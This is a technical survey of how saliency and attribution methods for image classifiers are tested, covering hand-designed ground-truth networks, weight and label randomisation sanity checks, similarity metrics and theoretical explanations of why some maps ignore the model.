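The networks with u = 8, 16 and 64 have steps v that differ by less than 0.001, yet their integrated-gradients maps look different. Hao grants that this doesn't break implementation invariance, since the three functions are not exactly equal, but concludes that the intuition behind the axiom fails in practice. A milder reading is possible, because the networks are nearly equal on whole symbols but not on fractions of a symbol. As the last column shows, one-tenth of an a adds 0.66 to the counter at u = 8 and 1.00 at u = 64. Integrated gradients averages over such fractional inputs, so the three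 networks are far from equal along its path. Its maps may therefore be correct by its own definition but of little use to someone who cares only about strings.

### Hand-set networks for images

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, applied the same idea to image classifiers. They first showed why a designed dataset is not enough. In one of their artificial datasets, objects in the center and at the edge of the image were both meant to matter, but a trained network reached 100% accuracy using only the objects at the edge. A tester who judged attribution maps against the intended features would have marked a faithful map as wrong. The same doubt applies to other tests that control only the task, such as the toy arithmetic problem that *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (2019) used as a sanity check.

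Their main network has 17 layers and 675,033 parameters. It receives an image with patches of several colors on a plain background and names the color that covers the most pixels. It does this by detecting each color and counting. To detect the number N in one color channel, it combines ReLUs:

I_N(x) = ReLU(I_{>N−1}(x) − I_{>N}(x))

I_{>i}(x) = ReLU(ReLU(x − i) − ReLU(x − i − 1))

For whole numbers, I_N(x) is 1 if x = N and 0 otherwise. A pixel has the right color if the detectors for red, green and blue all fire, so the network computes ReLU(I_R + I_G + I_B − 2). Pixels of the same color in the patches matter equally. Pixels of the target color raise that color's probability, and pixels of the competing colors lower it.

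Because the correct map is known, Zhang and colleagues could score each method directly. Precision is the share of a map's total attribution that falls on relevant pixels. Recall is the attribution on relevant pixels relative to what a perfect map would give them. F₁ combines the two, and a method fails if its F₁ is below 0.5.

DeepSHAP passed when the signs of its scores were ignored and failed when positive or negative scores were tested separately. It found the relevant pixels but often gave them the wrong sign, even for neighboring pixels of similar color. LIME's result depended on how it divided the image into regions. It failed with the Felzenszwalb segmentation algorithm and passed with SAM. With Quickshift, it failed when the threshold was raised to 0.6, so the choice of threshold also matters. Grad-CAM, IBA and extremal perturbation passed on positive features when their maps were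 compared with an answer key that had been smoothed to allow for their blurriness.

Integrated gradients and occlusion failed with a black baseline, (0, 0, 0), and passed when the baseline was the true background color, (20, 20, 20). The two colors are hard to tell apart by eye. Part of the improvement follows from the formulas alone, because a background pixel equal to the baseline always scores zero, which raises precision whatever the network does. The experiment still shows that a small error in the baseline can make a method fail the test, and nobody knows the true baseline for an ordinary photograph.

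Zhang and colleagues also used the network to check the tests that blank part of an input. They added channels that stay inactive on the expected colors but disturb the count when any other color appears. These channels imitate a trained network's unpredictable behavior on unfamiliar images, and the researchers could switch them on and off. They then ranked the attribution methods with Sensitivity-n, insertion (which adds pixels in order of their scores) and deletion (which removes them), and compared each ranking with the one from the answer key, using a rank correlation in which 1 means the same order.

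| Network's response to unfamiliar colors | Insertion | Deletion | Sensitivity-n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| None | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.81 |

The unpredictable response made all three tests less reliable, and the insertion ranking became essentially unrelated to the true one. This supports the objection that blanking can measure a network's response to unfamiliar inputs. But insertion reached only 0.42 even without the unpredictable response, so unfamiliar inputs are not the only problem with the insertion test.

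Zhang and colleagues accept that their network does not fully resemble a trained one. For example, the detector for the color (255, 127, 0) has a flat response along the straight line from the background color until the last 0.3%. A trained classifier probably responds more gradually, so methods that rely on slopes may do better or worse on it than they do here. The study also covers only convolutional networks and simple fully connected ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that follow-up work could extend the test to transformers by adding a self-attention module, the component that relates the parts of an input to each other.

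## Randomising a model's weights or training labels

Zhang and colleagues knew the correct map because they had designed the network. Nobody knows the correct map for an ordinary trained network, but a tester can destroy what the network has learned and check whether the map changes. Adebayo and colleagues proposed two such tests. The weight randomisation test replaces trained weights with random numbers, and the label randomisation test trains a second network on shuffled labels.

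### The weight randomisation test

The usual version is cascading randomisation, which starts at the output layer and works down to the input:

1. Choose a trained network, an attribution method and a set of images. Compute and store the map for each image.
2. Replace the weights of the output layer with random numbers, leaving the other layers as they are.
3. Recompute the map for each image, explaining the same class as before, and calculate its similarity to the stored map.
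4. Randomise the next layer as well and repeat step 3. Continue until every layer is random.
5. Average the similarity over the images and plot it against the number of randomised layers.

The maps from the random networks only need to differ from the stored maps. They don't need to make sense, because the networks' outputs don't either. If the similarity curve stays high throughout, the method gives nearly the same map for a trained network and a random one, so it fails the test.

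For independent randomisation, the tester changes step 4 by restoring each layer to its trained weights before randomising the next, so only one layer is random at a time.

A very small network shows the difference. Its hidden unit computes h = 2x₁ − x₂, and its output is v × h, with v = 1. Suppose the random draws are −0.5 for v and (−1, 3) for the weights of h. At the input (1, 3), the results are:

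| Random layers | Output | Gradient | Gradient × input |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | (2, −1) | (2, −3) |
| Output layer only | 0.5 | (−1, 0.5) | (−1, 1.5) |
| Both layers (end of the cascade) | −4 | (0.5, −1.5) | (0.5, −4.5) |
| Hidden layer only (independent) | 8 | (−1, 3) | (−1, 9) |

Randomising the output layer halves both gradient scores and reverses their signs. A heatmap of their magnitudes, rescaled to fill the color range, would look the same as before because the network has only one hidden unit. With many units, new output weights would combine them in different proportions, which would usually change the relative magnitudes of the scores.

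Independent randomisation can reveal failures that the cascade hides. Suppose a method uses only the output layer's weights. In the cascade, the similarity between its map and the original drops at the first step and stays low, just as it would for a method that uses every layer. When the tester randomises only a hidden layer, the method's map stays the same.

### Four similarity scores

Adebayo and colleagues scaled each map to lie between −1 and 1 and compared pairs of maps with four scores.

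Spearman correlation compares the order of the pixels. It ranks the pixels of each map from lowest to highest score. With n pixels and no ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

where dᵢ is the difference between pixel i's ranks in the two maps. The result is 1 for the same order, −1 for the reverse order and about 0 for unrelated orders. The signed version ranks the scores as they are, so the most negative score gets rank 1. The absolute version drops the signs before ranking.

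The two versions can disagree completely. Take a map with four pixels, (4, −3, 2, −1), and reverse every sign to get (−4, 3, −2, 1). The magnitudes are the same, so the absolute correlation is 1. For the signed version, the ranks change from (4, 1, 3, 2) to (1, 4, 2, 3). The squared differences add up to 9 + 9 + 1 + 1 = 20, and ρ = 1 − 120/60 = −1. Other changes to the map give other combinations:

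| Second map | Signed Spearman | Absolute Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| (4, −3, 2, −1), unchanged | 1 | 1 |
| (−4, 3, −2, 1), every sign reversed | −1 | 1 |
| (4, 3, −2, −1), two signs reversed | 0.2 | 1 |
| (1, −2, 3, −4), same signs, order of magnitudes reversed | 0.6 | −1 |

There are 16 ways to choose which of the four signs to reverse. Each choice has an opposite that reverses the other signs instead, and their signed correlations cancel. The signed correlation therefore averages exactly 0 over all 16 choices, while the correlation between absolute values is always 1. If randomising a network scrambled a map's signs but left its magnitudes alone, a tester would see a signed correlation near zero and an unchanged heatmap of magnitudes.

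The structural similarity index, SSIM, compares the maps in small windows, here 5 pixels wide, and averages the results. For windows a and b with means μ, variances σ² and covariance σ_ab, it is

SSIM = (2μ_a μ_b + C₁)(2σ_ab + C₂) / ((μ_a² + μ_b² + C₁)(σ_a² + σ_b² + C₂))

The small constants C₁ and C₂ keep the divisor above zero. Identical windows score 1.

SSIM does not reliably detect sign changes. If we scale the four-pixel map to (1, −0.75, 0.5, −0.25), treat it as one window and use the common constants 0.0004 and 0.0036, the SSIM between the map and its sign-reversed copy is about 0.97. It is positive because both factors in the numerator become negative, so their product is positive. In a window with a mean of zero, only the covariance changes sign, and the SSIM is close to −1.

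The last score uses histograms of oriented gradients (HOG). Here "gradient" means the change in brightness across the map, treated as an image. The procedure divides each map into cells of 16 × 16 pixels and adds up the strength of the edges in each direction within each cell. The score is the Pearson correlation between the two maps' lists of totals. The standard software routine that Adebayo and colleagues used treats opposite directions as the same, so reversing every sign in a map leaves its HOG description unchanged.

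Adebayo and colleagues compared the gradient maps of 50 ImageNet photographs with random noise to find out what scores to expect from unrelated maps. All four scores were within 0.002 of zero on average. This is a baseline for grainy maps like the gradient's, but maps that are smooth or mostly blank may score higher even if they have nothing else in common. For example, in a window where both maps are zero, SSIM is C₁C₂/(C₁C₂) = 1.

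### The 2018 results

In their 2018 experiments on ImageNet photographs, Adebayo and colleagues randomised Inception v3 in 17 stages, one block of layers at a time, including the biases and the variables of its normalisation layers. They also tested a small convolutional network and a small fully connected one, which they trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing). They drew the random weights from a normal distribution with its extremes cut off, and a uniform distribution gave the same results.

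Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed as the cascade progressed, so Adebayo and colleagues counted both methods as passing. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps hardly changed on any of the networks, even when every layer was random. Sarpong and Commey call the failure of guided backpropagation the study's most discussed finding. In one example, a network was trained to estimate a child's age from an X-ray of the bones, and its guided backpropagation map was virtually indistinguishable from the map made with random weights.

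Gradient times input and integrated gradients fell in between. In their maps for a photograph of a junco, a small bird, the bird's outline was still visible after several blocks of Inception v3 were randomised. Absolute Spearman correlation, SSIM and HOG similarity also remained high. But signed Spearman correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised, and its curves for both methods coincided with the curve for the plain gradient.

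Adebayo and colleagues gave these two methods neither a pass nor a fail. Whether the maps are sensitive enough depends on how people read them. The signs, which show which pixels count for the class and which count against it, differ between the trained and random networks' maps. But a heatmap of magnitudes shows the outline of a bird for both networks, so a reader could take either map for an explanation of the trained one.

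Grad-CAM's pass also depends on which similarity score is used. On Inception v3, its SSIM was among the highest, along with that of guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, the two methods that failed. Grad-CAM drops negative values and produces smooth maps, so its high SSIM may come partly from windows that are blank both before and after randomisation. A tester using only SSIM would probably have failed all three methods.

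Randomising each layer independently gave similar results. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps stayed almost the same whichever layer was random, so these two failing methods are insensitive to every layer tested. The cascade alone could not have established this. Gradient times input and integrated gradients maps still showed the structure of the input.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, dispute the 2018 evaluation on causal grounds.

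### Training on shuffled labels

A network with random weights has learned nothing. In the label randomisation test, the tester compares two networks that have both learned their training data, one with the true labels and one with randomised labels. Only the network trained on the true labels has learned a real relationship between the inputs and their labels.

The tester shuffles the labels in a copy of the training set, so that a picture of a 7 may carry the label 3. The number of examples with each label stays the same. With ten equally common classes, about one image in ten keeps its correct label by chance. The tester then trains a new network of the same design on the shuffled set and computes maps for the same test images from this network and the original network, trained on the correct labels.

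A large network can memorise shuffled labels. Adebayo and colleagues trained networks until their predictions matched the shuffled labels for more than 95% of the training images. On new images the networks did no better than guessing, because shuffling had removed any real connection between images and labels.

If a method gives the same map for a network trained on real labels and one trained on random labels, the map can't explain how the real labels relate to the images. Adebayo and colleagues give the example of a network trained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. If its explanations are the same as those for a network trained on the real diagnoses, they don't show how a scan relates to its diagnosis.

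"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" reports the random-label test only for MNIST and Fashion MNIST, with the two small networks. The gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially, and the Grad-CAM maps broke up into disconnected pieces. Guided backpropagation did better than in the random-weight test, because its maps changed visibly. But for a handwritten 0, it still gave positive scores to most of the digit, which a viewer could easily accept as an explanation.

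With gradient times input and integrated gradients, many attributions changed sign but the digit remained clear. This almost inevitably happens on MNIST, because gradient times input always gives zero on the black background. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) shows the same effect in a version of AlexNet, a convolutional network, trained on randomised MNIST labels. The shape of a 3 is still visible in the gradient times input map, but the paper's proposed method removed it.

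In the label test, a changed map is harder to interpret than an unchanged one. The new labels may have caused the change, but training a network again from a new starting point can also change its maps, even with the same labels. To separate the two effects, a tester would have to train another network on the true labels and compare its maps as well. An unchanged map isn't ambiguous in this way, because neither the new labels nor the new training made a difference.

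The label test also takes longer, because it requires training a network until it has memorised a data set, while randomising weights takes almost no time. This is probably why many later studies run only the weight test.

### A 2026 replication on three networks

In May 2026, *Playing the Network Backward* repeated the cascading test with 565 ImageNet photographs and three pretrained networks: two convolutional networks (VGG-16 and ResNet-50) and a vision transformer (ViT-B/16). It compared the maps from each trained network with those from its randomised copy, using absolute Spearman correlation ("rank" in the table) and HOG similarity. Values near zero mean that the map changed almost completely.

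DeepLIFT, like DeepSHAP, passes back differences from a baseline. KernelSHAP blanks random combinations of image regions and fits an additive model to the outputs. LRP-ε is the version of LRP that Hao used, and LRP-γ gives extra weight to positive contributions. The researchers' own methods are the Stopping Game, based on the gradient, and the Routing Game, based on LRP. The last five methods in the table are for transformers.

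| Method | VGG-16 rank | VGG-16 HOG | ResNet-50 rank | ResNet-50 HOG | ViT-B/16 rank | ViT-B/16 HOG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.013 | 0.009 | 0.148 | 0.134 | −0.003 | 0.041 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.084 | 0.101 | 0.233 | 0.214 | 0.010 | 0.038 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.207 | 0.348 | 0.277 | 0.424 | 0.272 | 0.362 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.216 | 0.340 | 0.224 | 0.351 | – | – |
| LRP-ε | 0.341 | 0.457 | 0.250 | 0.393 | 0.165 | 0.300 |
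| LRP-γ | 0.092 | 0.370 | 0.254 | 0.130 | 0.027 | 0.234 |
| Grad-CAM | −0.007 | 0.069 | 0.020 | 0.072 | – | – |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.180 | 0.129 | −0.502 | 0.151 | – | – |
| Layer-CAM | −0.011 | 0.052 | 0.266 | 0.145 | – | – |
| LIME | 0.257 | 0.864 | 0 (constant) | 0 (constant) | 0.248 | 0.861 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.075 | 0.868 | 0 (constant) | 0 (constant) | 0.131 | 0.867 |
| Stopping Game, tuned | 0.289 | 0.456 | – | – | – | – |
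| Routing Game, default | 0.299 | 0.535 | 0.217 | 0.344 | 0.454 | 0.469 |
| Routing Game, tuned | 0.284 | 0.287 | 0.180 | 0.316 | 0.450 | 0.310 |
| Attention rollout | – | – | – | – | 0.120 | 0.153 |
| AttnLRP | – | – | – | – | 0.124 | 0.176 |
| DAVE | – | – | – | – | 0.178 | 0.323 |
| GAE | – | – | – | – | −0.009 | 0.130 |
| TIBAV | – | – | – | – | −0.175 | 0.150 |

The table shows results for the end of the cascade, which the researchers call full randomisation. But they left the normalisation layers at their trained values, and in the transformer they also kept the trained weights that produce the queries, keys and values, which determine how image patches exchange information. ViT-B/16 has 12 blocks and represents each patch with 768 numbers, so these weights come to 12 × 3 × 768² ≈ 21 million out of roughly 86 million. About a quarter of the "fully randomised" transformer was therefore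 still trained, and some of the similarity in the last two columns may be a correct response to that quarter. The gradient's values are near zero, so the trained part doesn't make every method's maps similar.

### Which 2018 verdicts hold up

In the replication, Grad-CAM passes again on both convolutional networks, with rank correlations of −0.007 and 0.020. The replication has no Grad-CAM result for the transformer.

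The gradient passes very clearly on VGG-16 and the transformer but less clearly on ResNet-50, where the rank correlation is 0.148. That is too large to be sampling noise, because the correlation between two unrelated noise maps of 224 × 224 pixels would typically be within about 0.0045 of zero for a single image, and averaging over 565 images would bring it closer still. The gradient changed more than integrated gradients on all three networks and by both scores.

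SmoothGrad changed substantially in the 2018 label test. In the 2026 weight test, it did about as well as the gradient on the transformer, but on ResNet-50 its rank correlation was 0.233, slightly above DeepLIFT's. The ResNet-50 results alone would give little reason to group SmoothGrad separately from DeepLIFT.

Results on all three networks support the 2018 finding that integrated gradients keeps some visible structure, with moderate rank correlations (0.207 to 0.277) and HOG similarities (0.348 to 0.424). For a single pair of maps, a rank correlation of 0.272 means that the ranks in one map account for only about 7% of the variance in the other's ranks (0.272² ≈ 0.07). So the randomised network's maps still resemble the originals, but the pixels' order has mostly changed.

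The other half of that finding remains unchecked, because the 2026 researchers did not calculate signed correlations. They also didn't test guided backpropagation, Guided Grad-CAM or gradient times input, or run the label test. Their results therefore neither confirm nor cast doubt on the most serious failures reported in 2018.

Near-total insensitivity still occurs in new methods. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) tests SplitLRP, which separates the network into streams with non-negative weights before passing relevance back. When the researchers randomised the last three feed-forward layers of VGG-16, SplitLRP maps kept a Spearman correlation of about 1.00 and a HOG similarity of about 0.99. Those layers turn image patterns into class scores, so a map that stays the same when they are randomised can't show why the network chose one class over another, although it could still describe what earlier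 layers detected. The researchers suspect that values in the non-negative streams grow too large during the backward pass.

### Results that depend on the network

Layer-CAM would pass on VGG-16, where its rank correlation was −0.011, but would look no better than integrated gradients on ResNet-50, where it was 0.266. LRP-ε had the highest rank correlation of any method on VGG-16 (0.341), but about half that on the transformer (0.165). A pass or fail therefore applies only to the network tested, and anyone using the method on another network needs to repeat the test.

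How a network was trained may also matter. In experiments on 11 image classifiers, Cedro and Chlebus found that pretraining made attribution maps depend more on learned weights.

The researchers set the similarity to 0 by convention for LIME and KernelSHAP on ResNet-50. After randomisation, blanking regions of the image no longer affected the network's output, so both methods gave every region the same score. This constant map is correct for a network that ignores those regions, but it has no order to correlate with the original. These zeros therefore differ from ordinary passes and provide little evidence about how the two methods respond to a network that has changed but still uses its input.

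Grad-CAM++ has a rank correlation of −0.502 on ResNet-50, the furthest from zero of any method, which means it has the most leftover structure. The original map still predicts a good deal about the new one, with the order partly reversed. A tester who looks for the lowest number instead of the one closest to zero would mistakenly rank Grad-CAM++ first, since no other method in the table is below −0.175.

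Two of the maps that kept the most structure after randomisation were also the most stable when small amounts of noise were added to the image. *Playing the Network Backward* reports that the default Routing Game had both the highest rank correlation on the transformer and the smallest worst-case change under input noise. On VGG-16, the most noise-resistant method was the tuned Stopping Game, which smooths the gradient's calculation to make it less fragile. It scored 0.289 in the randomisation test, compared with 0.013 for the plain gradient. Two cases don't establish a rule, but they give a reason to distrust stability as a sign of quality when nobody has run a randomisation test, since a map that never changes is also perfectly stable.

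### A change in the calculation that the map doesn't show

The 2026 researchers also measured whether the calculation behind the map had changed. They describe a backward pass as a random walk from the output to the pixels through the units of the network. Each network gives every possible path z a probability, P(z) for the trained network and Q(z) for the randomised one. The Hellinger distance between them is

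H = √(1 − Σ √(P(z) × Q(z))), summed over all paths z

It is 0 if the probabilities are identical and 1 if the networks have no paths in common.

The distance rose sharply when the first layer was randomised, then levelled off close to the value for two unrelated random networks (between 0.94 and 1.00). So the Routing Game's paths through the randomised transformer were almost unrelated to those through the trained one, although its maps for the two networks still had a rank correlation of 0.454.

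Both results can be true because a map records only how much weight reaches each pixel. Suppose a pixel is connected to the output through units A and B. If the trained network sends all of the pixel's weight through A and the random network sends the same amount through B, the Hellinger distance is 1 but the pixel's score is the same in both networks.

This finding doesn't fix the map's problem, because users see the map and not the paths. The researchers, who designed the Routing Game, say a map with this problem remains unsuitable for debugging a model.

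### Scores that disagree about one pair of maps

After randomisation, KernelSHAP's map on VGG-16 has a rank correlation of 0.075 with the original map, which indicates an almost complete change, and a HOG similarity of 0.868, which indicates very little change. The two measures differ because KernelSHAP gives one score to each region of the image, and the region boundaries depend only on the image. Randomisation changes the scores but leaves the edges in place. The rank correlation is more relevant to whether the scores depend on the model.

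The disagreement can also change direction between models. For LRP-γ, the rank correlation is much lower than the HOG similarity on VGG-16 (0.092 against 0.370) but higher on ResNet-50 (0.254 against 0.130), so no simple correction would turn one score into the other.

The 2026 researchers left out SSIM, arguing that similarity scores can stay deceptively high when structure from the input survives the randomisation. The same argument seems to apply to HOG, which they kept.

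Other studies add scores beyond the original four. One is cosine similarity, which multiplies the two maps pixel by pixel, adds up the results and divides by the product of the maps' lengths as vectors. It is a poor choice for smooth maps without negative values. For example, the maps (10, 11, 12, 13) and (13, 12, 11, 10) rank their pixels in opposite orders, so their Spearman correlation is −1, but their cosine similarity is 524/534 ≈ 0.98.

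*qZACH-ViT* (2026) reports this problem in a vision transformer that produces its own attribution map along with each prediction. After full randomisation, the rank correlation between the original and new maps across image patches was negative, and only 10.9% of the top tenth of patches were the same, when chance alone would give 10%. Yet the maps had a cosine similarity of 0.963, which on its own would look like a clear failure. Integrated gradients changed the most of any method by cosine similarity, with a score of 0.628.

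The same researchers found near-perfect cosine similarity for RISE and for a method based on attention, although the order of the patches had deteriorated for both. Both methods had done well on tests that perturb the input, and the researchers treated those results with caution.

Pearson correlation has a different weakness, which is that a few very large scores can dominate it because it compares the scores themselves instead of their ranks. For the maps (10, 3, 2, 1) and (10, 1, 2, 3), the Pearson correlation is 0.92, because the pixel with a score of 10 didn't change, but the Spearman correlation is only 0.2. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports a cascading test on a transformer called HiT. When the final classification layer was randomised, the absolute rank correlation fell more steeply than the absolute Pearson correlation. A tester who reported only the Pearson curve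 would have concluded that the maps depended less on that layer.

The choice of example image also matters, because a photograph that shows one method failing dramatically may show nothing unusual for another. *Playing the Network Backward* compared how much the maps for the 565 photographs changed at a matching stage of the cascade. For any one method, absolute Spearman and HOG largely agreed on which photographs' maps changed most, with correlations across images of 0.65 to 0.82. But the photographs whose gradient maps changed most were not generally those whose Routing Game maps changed most, with correlations between −0.10 and 0.30.

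## Why some attribution maps survive weight randomisation

Guided backpropagation and SplitLRP maps hardly changed when testers randomised the top layers of a network, but for different reasons. Gradient times input is a milder case, because its scores change while the outline of the image remains. Knowing why a map survives helps a user decide whether anything in it still depends on the model.

### Discarding negative signals

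In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) analysed guided backpropagation in an untrained network with one convolutional layer, a ReLU and an output layer. Every weight is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero. They proved that with enough filters, the attribution map is approximately a copy of the input image, whichever class it is meant to explain.

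A filter is a small list of weights that the network multiplies with each patch of the image. The ReLU is on when a filter w and a patch y have a positive product w·y, so the filters that are on point roughly towards the patch. If the weights have standard deviation c, and filters that are off count as zero, the average over many filters is

c/√(2π) × y/‖y‖

where ‖y‖ is the length of y as a vector. The parts of the filters that point in other directions cancel, which leaves the patch itself at a standard contrast.

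The signal sent back to each filter is that filter's output weight, which is equally likely to be positive or negative. In the plain gradient, the positive and negative signals largely cancel and leave noise. Guided backpropagation sets the negative signals to zero, so the copies of the patch add up.

Eight hidden units are enough to show this. Take the filters (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), and use each one twice, once with an output weight of 1 and once with −1. For the patch (2, 0), the first two filters are on. Guided backpropagation keeps only their copies with positive output weights and returns (1, 1) + (1, −1) = (2, 0), the patch itself. The gradient also subtracts the copies with negative output weights and returns (0, 0). For the patch (2, 1), the same filters are on, so guided backpropagation again returns (2, 0). The copy is crude because the filters have only four directions.

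The number of filters needed for a good copy grows with the patch size. Ignoring logarithmic factors, it is at most about p/ε², where p is the number of values in a patch and ε is the permitted error. A 3 × 3-pixel patch in three colors has p = 27, so keeping the error to 0.1 takes at most a few thousand filters.

The proof covers only random weights. For trained networks, Nie and colleagues argue that the filters respond to certain patches, such as those with edges, so the map becomes a partial copy of the image. To explain why this copy doesn't depend on the class, they compared two units in the first fully connected layer of VGG-16. The two units' weights had very similar histograms, and they infer that all units in the layer send back nearly the same map. This inference is weak because two units can have identical histograms even if their weights are in a different order.

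Their experiments are more convincing. Across 10,000 ImageNet photographs, guided backpropagation maps for two randomly chosen classes differed much less than gradient maps did, whether VGG-16 was trained or had random weights. In another experiment, they altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so that VGG-16 classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed a lot, but the guided backpropagation map stayed almost the same.

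Guided backpropagation depends on some of the weights. When Nie and colleagues randomised only the fully connected layers of a trained VGG-16, the map looked like that of the fully trained network, but it became blurry when they randomised only the first convolutional layer. In the 2018 sanity checks, the maps hardly changed even after full randomisation. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, confirmed that a bug in the 2018 code had kept the guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps identical when early layers were random. Their own guided backpropagation maps still stayed the same when they randomised the last layer, so the method still fails to explain the choice of class.

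### Products of non-negative matrices

Sarpong and Commey trace sanity-check failures to modified backpropagation rules in general, with guided backpropagation as their example. Several versions of LRP also fail, but for a different reason. One popular version, LRP-α1β0, passes relevance back only through positive contributions. If a unit in layer l receives contributions w_j h_j from the units below it, unit j gets the share

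[w_j h_j]⁺ / Σ_k [w_k h_k]⁺

where [z]⁺ means ReLU(z). The shares for a whole layer form a matrix with no negative entries, and the full backward pass is a product of these matrices:

r₀ = Z₁ Z₂ … Z_n r_n

Here r_n is the relevance at the output and r₀ is the attribution map. The later layers' matrices are on the right, so they act on r_n first, and the earlier layers' matrices act on the result.

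Multiplying non-negative matrices together makes the columns of the product more and more alike. Let A = [[2, 1], [1, 1]], where the inner brackets are the rows. The table gives the ratio of the top entry to the bottom entry in each column.

| Product | Matrix | Ratio in first column | Ratio in second column |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | [[2, 1], [1, 1]] | 2 | 1 |
| A² | [[5, 3], [3, 2]] | 1.67 | 1.5 |
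| A³ | [[13, 8], [8, 5]] | 1.625 | 1.6 |

Suppose that A³ describes three early layers of a network with a two-pixel input. The later layers might send back (1, 0) or (0, 1), which are completely different signals. The resulting maps are (13, 8) and (8, 5), which give the first pixel 61.9% and 61.5% of the credit, so the two heatmaps look the same after rescaling. A signal with mixed signs, such as (1, −2), produces (−3, −2), which is nearly the same pattern with the sign reversed. Sixt and colleagues sometimes saw this reversal when they randomised the last layer.

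"When Explanations Lie" (Sixt et al., 2020) proves that a product of non-negative matrices converges to a matrix whose columns all point in the same direction if the sequence of matrices approaches a limit, no column of that limit is zero, and no two of its columns are orthogonal. A real network has a finite number of layers, so the speed of convergence matters in practice, and it was exponential in the paper's simulations. Fully connected layers meet the conditions. A convolution with 1 × 1 filters does not mix positions in the image, so its columns converge only within each position. Convolutions with larger, overlapping filters converge more slowly than fully connected layers.

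Sixt and colleagues measured convergence in real networks by sending pairs of random signals backwards from the final layer and calculating the cosine similarity between the results at each earlier layer. They used VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small six-layer network, with 200 images. Every modified backpropagation method they tested reached a similarity of at least 0.99, except DeepLIFT and the basic LRP rule, which amounts to gradient times input in these networks. For LRP-α1β0, the median similarity was above 0.999999 even in the six-layer network. On a photograph of a cat and a dog, the LRP-α1β0 maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were almost identical.

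DeepLIFT provides the best evidence for the theory. It tracks positive and negative relevance separately but lets each affect the other through negative weights. Sixt and colleagues predicted that without this mixing the method would reduce to two non-negative chains and converge. When they removed the mixing, the method converged.

Negative entries do not always prevent convergence. The matrix [[2, −1], [−1, 1]] has column ratios of −2 and −1, and its square has ratios of −1.67 and −1.5, so its columns become nearly parallel just as quickly as those of A. LRP-α2β1, which subtracts negative contributions, still converged in the experiments. The theorem also doesn't cover guided backpropagation, whose backward ReLUs make the calculation non-linear, and Sixt and colleagues have only empirical evidence for PatternAttribution.

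*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) offers a competing account, in which these maps represent the input information the model uses in its decision rather than a score for each input. It also argues that earlier theories describe known behaviour but cannot predict anything new, though the DeepLIFT experiment looks like a counterexample.

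### SplitLRP and the last three layers

Convergence may also explain why SplitLRP maps survived when researchers randomised the last three layers of VGG-16. SplitLRP rewrites a network f as a difference g − h, where g and h have only non-negative weights. The rewriting relies on the identity

ReLU(a − b) = max(a, b) − b

which replaces a subtraction inside the ReLU with one outside it. The method then applies LRP to the two streams, so the backward pass is again a chain of essentially non-negative matrices. If the tester replaces the last layers with random numbers and splits those too, the new matrices are also non-negative.

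*Hidden Monotonicity* instead attributes the result to exploding gradients in the streams. That seems less likely, because LRP normalises the relevance at each layer, which the paper itself gives as the reason SplitLRP needs no further stabilisation in the backward pass. Sixt and colleagues' theorem predicts the result even without exploding gradients.

The similarity scores are what we would expect if the last three layers mainly set the overall strength of the map. Spearman correlation and HOG similarity stayed close to 1, but SSIM was only 0.45 to 0.56. Multiplying every score in a map by the same positive number leaves the first two measures unchanged but can lower SSIM. Deconvolution, a relative of guided backpropagation, had almost the same rank correlation (0.999) on the same test. Nie and colleagues had predicted that deconvolution would copy the input in networks with max-pooling,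 which VGG-16 has.

### Multiplying by the input

Gradient times input does not converge in this way, since it uses the true gradient. Its maps keep the outline of the image because the method multiplies the gradient by the image. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*, by Gupta and Arora, illustrates this with two random vectors, ξ₁ and ξ₂. Multiplying an image x by each vector, pixel by pixel, gives two products that look quite similar.

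Multiplying gradients by the input can greatly raise the similarity score between two maps. If an image has 20 white pixels (1) and 80 black pixels (0), multiplying it by two unrelated random gradients produces two maps that are zero on the same 80 pixels. With tied pixels sharing a rank, the Spearman correlation between the maps' absolute values averages 0.98. The correlation between the signed maps averages 0, because the signs on the white pixels are random.

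This matches the 2018 results for gradient times input and integrated gradients, where the absolute correlation stayed high while the signed correlation fell to about zero. An image of a handwritten digit is close to this example. Few pixels in a photograph are exactly zero, so the effect is weaker, but bright areas still tend to get larger scores than dark ones.

LIME's maps reproduce some of the input's structure even though LIME doesn't multiply by the input. It scores superpixels, which are patches of similar neighboring pixels, so their boundaries often follow the outlines of objects. This would explain why LIME, like KernelSHAP, had a much higher HOG similarity than rank correlation on VGG-16 in the 2026 replication.

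A user can correct for superpixel boundaries by ignoring the regions' shapes and comparing only their scores. Multiplication by the input is harder to correct for, because a low score may mean either that the pixel is dark or that the model does not use it.

### Edges in an untrained network

A convolutional layer applies each filter at every position, so its output resembles the image even before training. For example, if a row of pixels has the values 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5 and a random filter (−0.5, 1.2) covers two pixels at a time, the outputs are 0.7, 0.7, 5.5, 3.5 and 3.5, with a peak at the edge. Another random filter, (0.5, 1.2), gives 1.7, 1.7, 6.5, 8.5 and 8.5, which has no peak but still shows the step in brightness. In a random fully connected layer, each unit has a separate weight for every pixel, so the layer treats neighboring pixels no differently from distant ones.

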